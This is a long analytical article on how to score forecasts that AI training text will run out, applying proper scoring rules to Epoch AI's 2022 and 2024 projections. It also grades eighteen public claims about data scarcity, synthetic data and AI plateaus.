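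The penalty discourages intervals that are too narrow, and the width term discourages intervals that are too wide. Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods of producing 95 per cent intervals on 100,000 simulated forecasts each. All three methods' intervals contained the outcome about 95 per cent of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals, 3.79 units wide on average, scored 10.64, which was worse than the 9.55 scored by a method with intervals 4.00 units wide. It did worse because its intervals shrank most when the outcome was hardest to predict.

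The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the forecaster's whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − H(y))² dy

F(y) is the forecast probability that the event happens by date y. H(y) is 0 for dates before the event and 1 from then on. The integral adds up the Brier scores for the question "will it happen by date y?" over every date y, and the result is in years. A forecast that names a single date with certainty scores the number of years by which it missed, so we can use the CRPS to compare a full distribution with a claim such as "2026".

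| Score | What the forecaster must provide | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | One probability | Yes-or-no questions with rough probabilities |
| Logarithmic | One probability, or a probability for each period | Small probabilities, and events that have not happened yet |
| Interval | Two dates and a confidence level | Forecasts published only as a range |
| CRPS | A full distribution | Comparing distributions with single dates |

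### The 2022 forecast under two readings

Assuming datasets kept growing at their historical rate, Epoch AI gave a 90 per cent interval of 2023.5 to 2025.7 for when high-quality text would run out. A scorer can test either whether training datasets have reached the estimated stock of 9 trillion words or whether developers have used all the text that is actually good enough to train on.

On the fixed-figure reading, the forecast was right. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, passed the threshold in April 2024 (2024.3). The date lies inside the interval, so the score is just the width:

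2025.7 − 2023.5 = 2.2

The result doesn't change if the stock is assumed to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year, which raises the threshold to about 9.6 trillion words. It also doesn't change if the threshold is set at the top of Epoch AI's range, 17 trillion words, which would have grown to about 19 trillion by April 2025. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens passed that in the same month, still inside the interval. The result could change only if a developer that keeps its figures secret had passed the threshold before the middle of 2023. If one passed it at 2023.2, for example, the interval began 0.3 years too late and the forecast scores 2.2 + 20 × 0.3, or 8.2.

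On the usable-text reading, the event has probably not happened. The forecast has already missed by 2026.92 − 2025.7 = 1.22 years, so the score is at least

2.2 + 20 × 1.22 = 26.6

Villalobos and colleagues give the interval to two decimals in their paper, as 2023.55 to 2025.75, and using those figures lowers the score to 25.6. Each further month without exhaustion adds about 1.7. If exhaustion came at the start of 2028, the median of Epoch AI's later projection, the final score would be 48.2.

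The usable-text reading is the better test of the forecast. The fixed-figure reading uses Epoch AI's own estimate of the stock as its threshold, so an error in that estimate cannot count against the forecast. If Epoch AI had put the stock at 4 trillion words and brought its date forward to match, the forecast could still have been scored as correct. The fixed-figure reading therefore tests only how well Epoch AI predicted the growth of datasets. Readers who heard that text would run out took this as a claim about the world's text, and whether that claim is true also depends on how much usable text exists.

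### Scoring an event that has not happened

A forecast is censored when its event has not happened by the day of scoring. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only that each survivor's date of death is later than the end of the study.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, recommend treating the forecast in the same way as the observation. The scorer merges all dates after the scoring day into a single outcome, "not yet", and then applies an ordinary proper score. For the logarithmic score, this gives

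−ln(1 − F(c))

where c is the scoring day. The forecaster is scored on the probability left for "not yet".

The 2022 forecast put a probability of at most 5 per cent on dates after 2025.7, so on the usable-text reading it scores at least 3.0 (−ln 0.05). The published figures don't show how much of that 5 per cent lay beyond December 2026. If the upper tail followed a normal curve fitted to the median and the upper limit, the probability of a date after December 2026 was about 1 in 2,200, and the score would be 7.7.

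The 2024 forecast has an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032 and a median of 2028, so it put 10 per cent before 2026 and 50 per cent before 2028. Linear interpolation between those points gives

F(2026.92) = 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.92/2 = 0.284

That leaves 71.6 per cent for "not yet", and a score of −ln 0.716, or 0.33.

Yanagisawa (2023) explains in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* that some guesswork of this kind is unavoidable when a forecaster gives probabilities for only a few dates and the scoring day falls between them. Here the effect is limited, because the probability of exhaustion by December 2026 must lie between 10 and 50 per cent, which puts the score between 0.11 and 0.69. If "2026" meant the end of the year, the score would be no higher than 0.11.

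On these figures, the fact that usable text has not run out favours the 2024 forecast by at least 71.6 to 5, or 14 to 1. Part of this advantage comes from its later publication, since its authors knew by June 2024 that text had not yet run out. A fairer comparison gives the 2022 forecast the same information. By linear interpolation, that forecast gave a 53 per cent chance that text would run out after June 2024. The 5 per cent it gave to dates after 2025.7 is 9.4 per cent of that 53 per cent, so its chance of "not yet" rises to 9.4 per cent and its score improves to 2.4 at best. The outcome still favours the 2024 forecast by more than 7 to 1.

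The other scores also have censored versions. For the interval score, the scorer cuts off both the interval and the outcome at the scoring day. The 2024 forecast is therefore penalized only for the 0.92 years of its interval that have already passed. The penalty will rise to the full six years by 2032 if exhaustion has not come before 2026. For the CRPS, the integral stops at the scoring day. The table again uses linear interpolation and, for the fixed-figure reading, gives the logarithmic score for the calendar year in which the event happened.

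| Score on 1 December 2026 | 2022 forecast, fixed-figure reading | 2022 forecast, usable-text reading | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score | 2.2 | at least 26.6 | 0.9 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.89 | at least 3.0 | 0.33 |
| CRPS (years) | 0.22 | at least 1.8 | 0.04 |
| Brier score for "by 1 December 2026" | 0.0025 or less | at least 0.90 | 0.08 |

The scores for usable text hold only if no developer has secretly exhausted it. If the chance that one has is 7.5 per cent, the middle of the 5 to 10 per cent range suggested earlier, the expected Brier scores become about 0.84 for the 2022 forecast and 0.11 for the 2024 one, so the 2024 forecast still scores better.

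The 2024 forecast's low scores are provisional, because until an event happens, forecasts of later dates always score better. Someone who said in 2024 that text would never run out would have a perfect score of 0 today, but would get an infinite logarithmic penalty if it ever ran out.

The same method works for the 20 per cent estimate for 2040 only if the scorer adds an assumption about timing. If the chance of a slowdown was the same in every year from November 2022 to the start of 2040, the forecast implied about a 95 per cent chance of no slowdown by December 2026. Its logarithmic score so far is 0.05. Another thirteen years without a slowdown would add 0.17, for the total of 0.22 in the table of outcomes. The scores can be added because probabilities for successive periods multiply, so their logarithms add.

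### Choosing the day and the method

Both Yanagisawa and Jonkers's team assume that, after accounting for known differences between cases, the day observation stops is independent of the date of the event. Scorers can satisfy this assumption by fixing the scoring day in advance, but they violate it if they wait for a developer to announce a data shortage before publishing an assessment.

Leaving out forecasts whose events have not happened is a worse mistake. If ten forecasters name 2025 for ten different shortages and only two shortages occur, a scorer who keeps just those two cases will conclude that everyone was right. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) describes the usual correction in medicine, which gives extra weight to observed events. According to Yanagisawa, the common versions of the Brier score that use this correction are not proper. Jonkers and colleagues find that one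 of them is proper if the weights come from a correct model of when observation stops. They also find that weights calculated from the forecast being scored can rank a worse forecast above the true distribution. A scorer who uses a single fixed scoring day needs no weights.

Questions that can end early cause a related problem. Some forecasting platforms multiply a forecaster's Brier score by the share of the question's lifetime in which they took part. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that this weighting makes the score improper. If a question planned for 100 days ends after 10, someone who forecast for those 10 days gets a weight of 100 per cent rather than 10 per cent.

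Suppose a forecaster plans to take part for 10 days and sees a 5 per cent chance that a developer will announce within that time that it has run out of text. Assume that otherwise no announcement comes at all. A Yes then counts ten times as much as a No, and the best probability to quote is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.34

The platform would publish a forecast of 34 per cent for someone who believes the probability is 5 per cent. Questions about whether developers have run out of data yet are especially prone to this distortion, because they can resolve early only if the answer is Yes.

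### Scoring supply and demand

To score the stock and demand estimates separately, it makes sense to measure errors in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), because datasets grow by multiplication. An estimate of twice the true value then counts the same as an estimate of half the true value.

The 2024 projection started from datasets of 10 trillion tokens growing 2.4-fold a year. Counting from the paper's publication in June 2024, it implies

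10 trillion × 2.4^2.5 = 89 trillion tokens

by December 2026. Counting from the start of 2024 gives 129 trillion. The 2022 paper's demand estimate, which assumed that datasets doubled every 15.8 months from a base of about 2.5 trillion tokens, implies much less. The table compares the projections with Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, the largest disclosed total for text. The ranges reflect uncertainty about the growth rate alone.

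| Projection for 1 December 2026 | Central value (trillions of tokens) | Range | Central value compared with 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 paper | 22 | 13–54 | Too low by a factor of 1.6 |
| 2024 paper | 89 | 47–158 | Too high by a factor of 2.5 |

So the older demand estimate did better against disclosed datasets, although its accompanying date did worse. The 2024 projection's 95 per cent interval spans 0.53 orders of magnitude. Since 36 trillion tokens lies 0.12 orders of magnitude below the interval, the interval score is 0.53 + 40 × 0.12, or about 5.3, ten times what it would be if the figure had fallen inside. Using Inkling's mixed total of 45 trillion tokens would lower the score to about 1.4.

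If 36 trillion tokens is treated as only a lower limit, the demand projection is scored on the probability it gave to a dataset of at least that size. That probability is 99.8 per cent if the errors in the projected growth rate follow a normal curve on the logarithmic scale, which makes the logarithmic score about 0.002. The projection passes this test, but the test was very easy to pass. The same figure can therefore be read as a clear miss or as almost no evidence, depending on whether it is treated as a lower limit. The fairest conclusion is that the 2024 demand projection was too high for open developers and remains untested for closed ones.

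The error in the 2022 estimate of the stock is much larger. Its 90 per cent interval ran from 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion words, a width of 0.57 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's later figures imply about 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable text, or 80 trillion words, which is 0.67 orders of magnitude above the top of the interval. The interval score is therefore 0.57 + 20 × 0.67, or about 14. Counting only the 45 per cent of web pages in English would halve the score to about 7. Both scores compare the 2022 estimate with Epoch AI's own later estimate rather than with a measured outcome.

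### Comparison with a baseline

A score means little until someone compares it with what a simple forecast would have achieved. A skill score makes this comparison. For penalties whose best possible value is 0, it is

skill = 1 − S / S₀

where S is the forecaster's average score and S₀ the baseline's. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1 and one no better than the baseline has a skill of 0. Worse forecasts have negative skill.

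The record of past predictions about technology limits suggests a baseline probability of about 40 per cent that text will run out near the forecast date. The 2022 forecast gave its interval a probability of 90 per cent.

| Exhaustion within the 2022 interval? | Forecast's Brier score | Baseline's Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (fixed-figure reading) | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| No (usable-text reading) | 0.81 | 0.16 | −4.1 |

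Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the score behind them is proper. This is because they divide by the baseline's score, S₀, which depends on the outcome. With a baseline of 40 per cent, the scorer divides the penalty by 0.36 if the answer is Yes and by 0.16 if it is No, so an error counts for more when the answer is No. A forecaster who believes the chance of Yes is 20 per cent has an expected skill of 0.44 for reporting 20 per cent and 0.50 for reporting 10 per cent. The advantage of misreporting a belief fades over many independent forecasts, but only a few forecasts about data exist. Subtracting one score from the other instead of dividing avoids the problem, because the forecaster cannot influence the baseline's score.

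A baseline for dates could assign the same chance of exhaustion to every year. At 10 per cent a year, a baseline starting in November 2022 has a logarithmic score of 0.43 by December 2026 (lower is better), while the 2022 forecast scores at least 3.0. A baseline starting in June 2024 scores 0.26, slightly better than the 2024 forecast's 0.33.

That small lead is weak evidence of which forecast is better, because the baseline gave more probability to late dates and so gains from each year that passes without exhaustion. If exhaustion came during 2028, the 2024 forecast would score better, since it gave that year about 10 per cent and the baseline gave it just under 7. The baseline's rate of 10 per cent is also a judgement, so a scorer should choose it before calculating the forecasters' scores and also report the results for a second rate.

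### How scorers go wrong

The easiest way to bias a score is to choose how to interpret the forecast after the fact. A defender of the 2022 forecast can quote 2.2 and a critic 26.6, both calculated correctly. Anyone who publishes one figure should also publish the other, and say which interpretation they would have chosen in 2022 and why.

Some critics count forecasts as failures before they are due. The 2024 projection gave about a 70 per cent chance that exhaustion would come after the end of 2026, so that date is not its deadline. It also left a 10 per cent chance for dates after 2032, so exhaustion later than that would not refute it outright. Of the six exhaustion dates that Villalobos and colleagues published in 2022, only the two for high-quality text are due, since the other intervals begin in 2028 or later.

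Those two dates also show why overlapping forecasts need care. They use different projections of demand but the same estimate of the stock. On the usable-text reading, the compute version, with an interval from 2023.2 to 2025.3, scores at least 2.1 + 20 × 1.62, or 34.5, which looks like a second failure. If the two intervals had been independent and well calibrated, both would have missed only 1 time in 100. Because they share a stock estimate, an error in it can make both miss, and the chance of a double miss could be close to 1 in 10.

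Epoch AI's dates therefore provide only one or two independent tests, even when tallied carefully. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter article by a participant in a large forecasting tournament, distinguishing skill from luck takes around 100 separate questions. *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021) also notes that an average score over a small set of forecasts is very uncertain. Although the scores can show that the 2022 interval was, on one reading, far too narrow, there are too few of them to establish whether Epoch AI is a good forecaster.

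Forecasters' average scores are directly comparable only if they cover the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. The 2022 and 2024 forecasts concern different stocks over different periods, so they can be compared only on whether usable text would run out by December 2026.

Counting only whether the event fell inside the interval rewards vague forecasts. Someone who gave 2023 to 2060 as a 90 per cent interval would almost certainly be right, but would get a 37-point penalty for its width. The 2022 forecast has 26.6 penalty points so far, and would finish with a worse score only if exhaustion came after about the middle of 2027. A narrow interval can therefore miss by more than a year and still score better than one too wide to be useful, which a count of hits would not show.

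### Questions that may never have an answer

Some claims about data, such as how fast AI would have improved with twice as much good text, have no outcome to compare with a forecast. Others won't have an outcome for decades.

When a question will take years to resolve, a scorer can use a prediction market's price as a temporary outcome. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, scores forecasts on unresolved market questions against the market's current estimate, then against the actual outcome once it is known. If a market put the chance of a data-driven slowdown by 2040 at 10 per cent, the 20 per cent estimate would have a provisional Brier score of (0.2 − 0.1)², or 0.01. This works only if the market is well informed, and the existing markets on data shortages are small and loosely worded.

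Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, which requires neither an outcome nor a market. In the version that *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes, an organiser divides people into groups and rewards each group according to how close its median answer is to a reference group's. Suppose the question is how many more points the best model would have scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of 2026 if twice as much good text had been available to developers since 2024. If one group's median is 1 point and the reference group's is 4, the first group's error is 3 points.

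Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might lead to accurate answers. The groups cannot coordinate, so each has to guess an answer the other is likely to reach. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice. The argument depends on that expectation, because groups that expect each other to repeat a familiar headline can match just as well by repeating it.

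Karger's team tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers later became known, so they could check its accuracy. They randomly assigned participants to reciprocal scoring, a proper scoring rule based on the real outcomes, or a control group. The two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* also reports that people under reciprocal scoring spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as those under proper scoring.

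The same review points out a weakness in the experiment. Participants had to predict the answers of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The researchers scored the superforecasters against the true outcomes, so participants had good reason to expect accurate answers from this reference group. Two ordinary groups that predict only each other's answers, on a question with no answer, don't have that reason. The experiment supports using a strong reference group more than it supports reciprocal scoring in general.

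Private knowledge is a particular problem for reciprocal scoring on questions about training data. An employee who knows from internal tests that a shortage of text held back a model would have to ignore this to correctly predict the forecasts of a panel of outsiders, so the best-informed person in the group would score worse for using what they know. Forecasters may also put in less effort, since one member of a large group can hardly change its median.

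*Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends the method as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores on topics that are hard to score objectively. For claims about data, an organiser could choose the reference group from people who forecast well on resolved questions, such as the size of the largest disclosed dataset a year ahead, and keep the groups from communicating. A close match would still show only that the forecasts agree, not that they are correct, so its score should not be averaged with Brier scores from resolved questions.

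## How to grade statements that carry no probability

Most public claims about a data shortage include no probability, and many include no date, so graders cannot use a scoring formula. They can still sort the claims into true and false if they fix the rules in advance. Of 18 well-known claims from 2022 to 2026, only eight can be graded so far, and two of those were true or mostly true. Claims that text had run out, that AI would stall, or that synthetic data would take over did badly.

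### How graders have judged futurists

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had volunteers grade 172 of them as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Of the grades from his nine volunteers, 42 per cent were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. A second group, from a website for volunteers, was harsher, grading 30 per cent as true or weakly true and 57 per cent as false or weakly false. Kurzweil himself had graded 102 of 108 predictions, or 94 per cent, as correct.

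Part of this gap may come from how graders count. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, one grader may record four errors and another only one. One reader counted a prediction as correct only if every part of it came true, and put Kurzweil's success rate at 10 to 20 per cent.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 graders and 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. About 24 per cent of the grades were true or weakly true, and 65 per cent were false or weakly false. The graders agreed moderately well. The standard deviation of their grades for each prediction averaged 0.97 on the five-point scale, where full agreement would give 0 and an even spread over all five grades would give 1.4. They agreed completely on only five predictions, all of which they called false.

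For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told graders to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. Under that rule, a forecaster can raise their success rate by predicting the obvious.

Arb Research, a consultancy, dealt with this by also grading difficulty. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes its study in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and found hundreds of predictions. It graded the difficulty of each from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend pointed to it). Heinlein was right about 35 per cent of the time. Asimov and Clarke were each right about half the time, but Karnofsky found Asimov's successes more impressive than Clarke's.

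Karnofsky chose the three writers because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, and they are famous for their stories rather than their forecasts. Arb's wide search also caught contradictions. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered the disease. A grader who found only one of these statements would have misjudged him.

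The score given to partly correct predictions can matter as much as the choice of graders. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), a self-graded record of forecasts from an annual review of the AI field, lists 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses for 2018 to 2024. The success rate is 53 per cent if partial hits earn nothing and 59 per cent if each earns half a point. For the ten forecasts from 2025, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses, the same choice moves the rate from 20 to 45 per cent.

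### A procedure for claims about data

A scorer should start with a search rule that someone else could repeat. The rule might cover every recorded interview from 2022 to 2026 with the heads and chief scientists of the five largest AI developers, and with the ten critics newspapers quoted most often. The search terms must also catch optimistic claims. A search for "data wall" would miss Dario Amodei's answer in Patel's August 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. When Patel asked why data was unlikely to be the constraint, Amodei guessed that it "will not be a blocker".

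Next, the scorer should find the original words, because a paraphrase may leave out a deadline. Villalobos and colleagues paraphrase Amodei's 10 per cent estimate without a deadline and cite a 2023 conversation with the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. This is probably the podcast episode that Metacast's *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023) dates to 21 July. The scorer has to check the recording to find out whether Amodei gave a deadline.

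The scorer should then split compound statements and label each part as a claim about exhaustion, a bottleneck, a plateau or the share of synthetic data. Separating predictions from other kinds of statement also helps. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposes a scheme for classifying predictions about AI. A related text by Armstrong and Sotala sets apart conditional predictions, such as a claim about what will happen if someone builds a certain kind of AI. The scorer cannot judge these until the condition is met.

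Four default rules settle most of the remaining doubts:

- "Soon" and "about to" mean within three years.
- "Run out" means that developers have used all the public human text worth training on.
- Words such as "may" and "could" do not affect the grade, but the grader records them.
- A prediction with no deadline stays open until events settle it.

Each of these is a judgement, and a scorer could choose differently, but the same rules must apply to optimists and pessimists.

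A grader can mark a statement true, mostly true, mostly false, false, too vague or open. "Too vague" is for claims that reasonable people could read in ways that lead to opposite answers. Armstrong's middle grade, "cannot decide", also covers clear claims for which the evidence is missing. The evidence is often missing for claims about closed developers' datasets, and a grader should mark those claims open.

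A vague claim can still be important. One speaker in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* suggests testing whole worldviews by listing indicators in advance and having people judge how well events match them. This would suit the dispute over whether AI is hitting a wall better than grading a single sentence.

At least two people should grade every claim without seeing each other's answers, and the scorer should report how often they agreed. Some agreement happens by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

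κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of claims on which the graders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two people agree on 14 of 20 claims, and each grades half the claims as false, a quarter as true and a quarter as too vague, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.375, and κ is (0.7 − 0.375) / 0.625, or 0.52. Agreement on 70 per cent of the claims is therefore only moderate after correcting for chance.

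Scorers should not turn words into probabilities just so that they can use a formula. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had meant a probability of about 65 per cent. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

### Eighteen claims and their grades

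The table applies these rules as of 1 December 2026. The grades are provisional because no second grader has checked them. The claims are well known and did not come from a systematic search.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Type | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Gary Marcus, AI critic | Deep learning may already be near diminishing returns | Plateau | False |
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Soon all data will be synthetic | Synthetic share | False |
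| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10% chance that scaling stagnates for lack of data | Bottleneck | Open |
| August 2023 | Dario Amodei | Data "will not be a blocker" | No bottleneck | Open |
| Early 2024 | Gary Marcus | No GPT-5 in 2024, or a disappointing one | Plateau | True |
| Early 2024 | Gary Marcus | No massive advance in 2024 | Plateau | Mostly false |
| April 2024 | Stanford AI Index | High-quality text could run out by the end of 2024 | Exhaustion | False |
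| April 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | More of training may consist of generating synthetic data | Synthetic share | Mostly true |
| May 2024 | Sam Altman | It would be "very strange" if training on masses of synthetic data worked best | Synthetic share | Too vague |
| 2024 | A forum post | AI is about to run out of fresh data | Exhaustion | Open |
| November 2024 | Dario Amodei | He bets that scaling laws will continue | No plateau | Open |
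| December 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | AI has reached "peak data" | Exhaustion | Too vague |
| January 2025 | Elon Musk, xAI | Training used up "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in 2024 | Exhaustion | False |
| January 2025 | Elon Musk | Synthetic data is the only way to add more | Synthetic share | False |
| 2025 | A forum post | A lack of records of long projects could delay advanced AI by years | Bottleneck | Open |
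| July 2025 | Dario Amodei | 20–25% chance that models stop improving within two years | Plateau | Open |
| July 2026 | Will Depue | Developers are "soon to hit the limits of public data" | Exhaustion | Open |
| July 2026 | Will Depue | Developers will spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030 | Spending | Open |

Musk's first claim fails by a wide margin. In 2024 the largest disclosed text dataset had 18 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens worth using. A closed developer may have used more, but Musk was talking about all human knowledge, much of which isn't online. In his second claim, he ignores licensed text, private text, images and repeated passes over the same data. A few months after he spoke, Alibaba reported doubling its dataset, partly with text extracted from documents. According to TRT World, Musk himself said that one weakness of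 synthetic data is the difficulty of knowing whether a model's answer is real or a hallucination.

Altman's 2023 prediction fails just as clearly, since developers still train on trillions of tokens of human-written text three years later. By May 2024 he had become more doubtful. In *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster*, O'Brien (2024) quotes him as saying that feeding a quadrillion synthetic tokens back into a model seemed "inefficient". Nobody can grade that remark without knowing what he was comparing it with. Zuckerberg's claim was more modest than Altman's first one, and the growth of reinforcement learning on model-written reasoning supports it. His claim rates as only mostly true because he gave no amount.

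Sutskever's phrase "peak data" is hard to grade because the comparison with oil allows more than one reading. An oil peak is the year of highest output, and plenty of oil remains in the ground afterwards. The phrase could mean that the supply of new text has stopped growing much, which is roughly right for the web. It could also mean that training datasets would stop growing, but the largest disclosed one doubled within five months of his talk.

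Marcus's 2022 claim, made in the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", did not depend on a shortage of data. GPT-4 came out a year later, and measured capabilities have risen ever since. In early 2024 he posted more specific predictions, including that the year would bring no GPT-5 and "no massive advance". He was right that OpenAI would not release GPT-5. But the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 16 points during 2024, mostly because of the reasoning model o1, so "no massive advance" is mostly false. A grader who took the absence of GPT-5 as Marcus's definition of "no massive advance" would call both claims true.

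Amodei's four claims are easier to understand together. In the August 2023 interview he said that running out of data was a practical problem that could happen, but that he wouldn't bet on it. That fits a 10 per cent chance. A scorer who saw only the words "will not be a blocker" might record his probability as zero. If data then stopped progress, the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, compared with 2.3 for a forecast of 10 per cent. In November 2024, as Willison (2024) quotes him, he again bet on scaling laws continuing but added that he was "not certain of that".

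His newest forecast is the most useful to a scorer. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he gave a 20 or 25 per cent chance that models would stop getting better at some point in the next two years. He listed data, computing power and reasons nobody understands as possible causes. If models are still improving in July 2027, his Brier score will be between 0.04 and 0.06. If they have stopped, it will be between 0.56 and 0.64, whatever the cause.

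Other statements from the same company would be too vague to grade. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow" for AI scaling*, he says he sees nothing slowing down, which describes the present, but "no end to the rainbow" specifies nothing measurable. In The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"*, his sister quotes colleagues as saying that "the exponential continues until it doesn't", which no outcome could prove wrong.

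Forecasters can be just as imprecise when they judge their own forecasts. Dario Amodei told Patel in a 2026 interview that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there". If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.3 months, a two-year error in timing means an error in task length of a factor of almost 50.

The two forum posts are more cautious than their themes suggest. The 2024 post says that developers will "naively" run out of fresh data, but concludes that outsiders cannot tell whether developers will find a way around this. The 2025 post replies to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems surpass human programmers by March 2027. The post argues that a model needs records of whole projects to learn work that lasts for months, and that hardly any such records are public. Models cannot yet do projects of that length reliably,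 so the claim remains untested.

Depue, who has worked as a researcher at OpenAI, makes the most precise undecided claim. In *A Stargate for Data*, he estimates that developers pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data. Reaching his threshold of $100 billion by the end of 2030 would take a 14-fold increase, or growth of about 80 per cent a year. He also calls a more than tenfold increase "quite reasonable", but a tenfold increase would give only $70 billion. Anyone writing a question based on his claim must also specify whether developers' internal spending counts, since the $7 billion excludes it.

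### How "2026 to 2032" became "by 2026"

Epoch AI's 2024 projection had a median of 2028 and an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032, conditional on current trends continuing. O'Brien's Associated Press article, published the same day, gave the full range but omitted the condition. Fortune ran the article under a headline about possible disaster for Google and Meta, although O'Brien predicts no disaster for either company and calls the seriousness of the problem debatable. PBS's headline for the same article gave only the earliest year.

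By early 2025, the earliest year in the forecast was being reported as the deadline. TRT World, citing the Guardian, reported that Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute had compared Musk's statement with a recent paper. According to TRT World, the paper suggested that publicly available data "could be depleted by 2026". If this was Epoch AI's paper, the article had also widened the claim from public human text to all public data. Epoch AI gave exhaustion about a 10 per cent chance before the start of 2026 and about 30 per cent before the end of that year, so a reader of the article would have mistaken an unlikely outcome for the main prediction.

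The article also presented the paper as support for Musk, but the two agree only that data is limited. Musk said the data had run out in 2024, and the paper put the most likely date several years later.

The year 2026 added to the confusion because it happens to appear in both of Epoch AI's projections with different meanings. In the first, it was roughly the latest likely date for high-quality text to run out, while in the second it was the earliest likely date for all public text to run out. Someone who heard "2026" both times would think Epoch AI had repeated its forecast, when it had moved the median by four years. Even O'Brien describes the first projection as a "2026 cutoff", although its median was 2024.

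Repetition also makes one estimate look like several. The Stanford AI Index took its warning from Epoch AI's first paper, so the two cannot count as separate failures. Depue writes that only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text exist, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock. Only about a third of that stock is distinct text.

### What the speakers stand to gain

Many of the speakers benefit if people believe them. Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that need investors to expect further progress, and admitting that data was running out could send money to a rival. Sutskever co-founded a company to pursue new research directions a few months before he announced the end of the old direction. Marcus has argued for years that deep learning is not enough, so his reputation depends partly on its having limits.

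Anyone with data to sell benefits from talk of scarcity. O'Brien reports that AI companies were already paying for access to Reddit's forums and to news articles. Depue argues that companies that supply human-made training data will remain excellent businesses, and his essay would benefit their owners whether or not he has a stake in them. Epoch AI sells neither data nor models, but O'Brien notes that its funders include supporters of effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on reducing the risks of AI.

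A speaker's interest in a claim should not change its grade, because an interested speaker can be right. It matters more while the claim is unresolved and listeners have to decide how far to trust someone with private knowledge. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. Amodei had a commercial reason to deny that his models might stop improving, so his estimate of a 20 to 25 per cent chance that they would is probably sincere. His flat denial that data would be a blocker is weaker evidence, since he declined to give details and any chief executive in his position would have wanted to say it.

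### How much the selection matters

Of the eight claims with a definite grade, five were about exhaustion or a plateau, and one of those was true. The other three were about synthetic data, and one of those was mostly true. Eight claims are far too few to show which side forecasts better, and a few reasonable changes would alter the overall result considerably.

| Choice | True or mostly true |
|---|---|
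| Grades as in the table of claims | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Leave out claims hedged with "may" or "could" | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Leave out Musk | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Measure the Stanford warning against Epoch AI's 2022 stock estimate | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Add two more predictions from Marcus's 2024 list | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The two extra predictions in the last row are that AI companies would start price wars and that nobody would find a robust cure for hallucinations. Most graders would probably mark both correct, but neither is about data or a plateau. A scorer who defines the topic loosely enough to include them can therefore improve Marcus's record without changing any grades.

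The eight claims are not a random sample, because journalists repeat bold statements more than careful ones, and bold statements are more often wrong. Four of the 18 claims are Amodei's, largely because he gives long interviews that others transcribe. Even if the eight were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 10 and 55 per cent.

The rule about deadlines also affects the result. Amodei's claim that data would not be a blocker has held up for more than three years, but it stays open because he set no date. If undated claims were instead graded on the day of scoring, his would probably count as true, and an undated prediction that AI will hit a wall would change from open to false. A scorer should therefore choose the rule before knowing which forecasters it helps.

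## Analyst projections of the share of synthetic data

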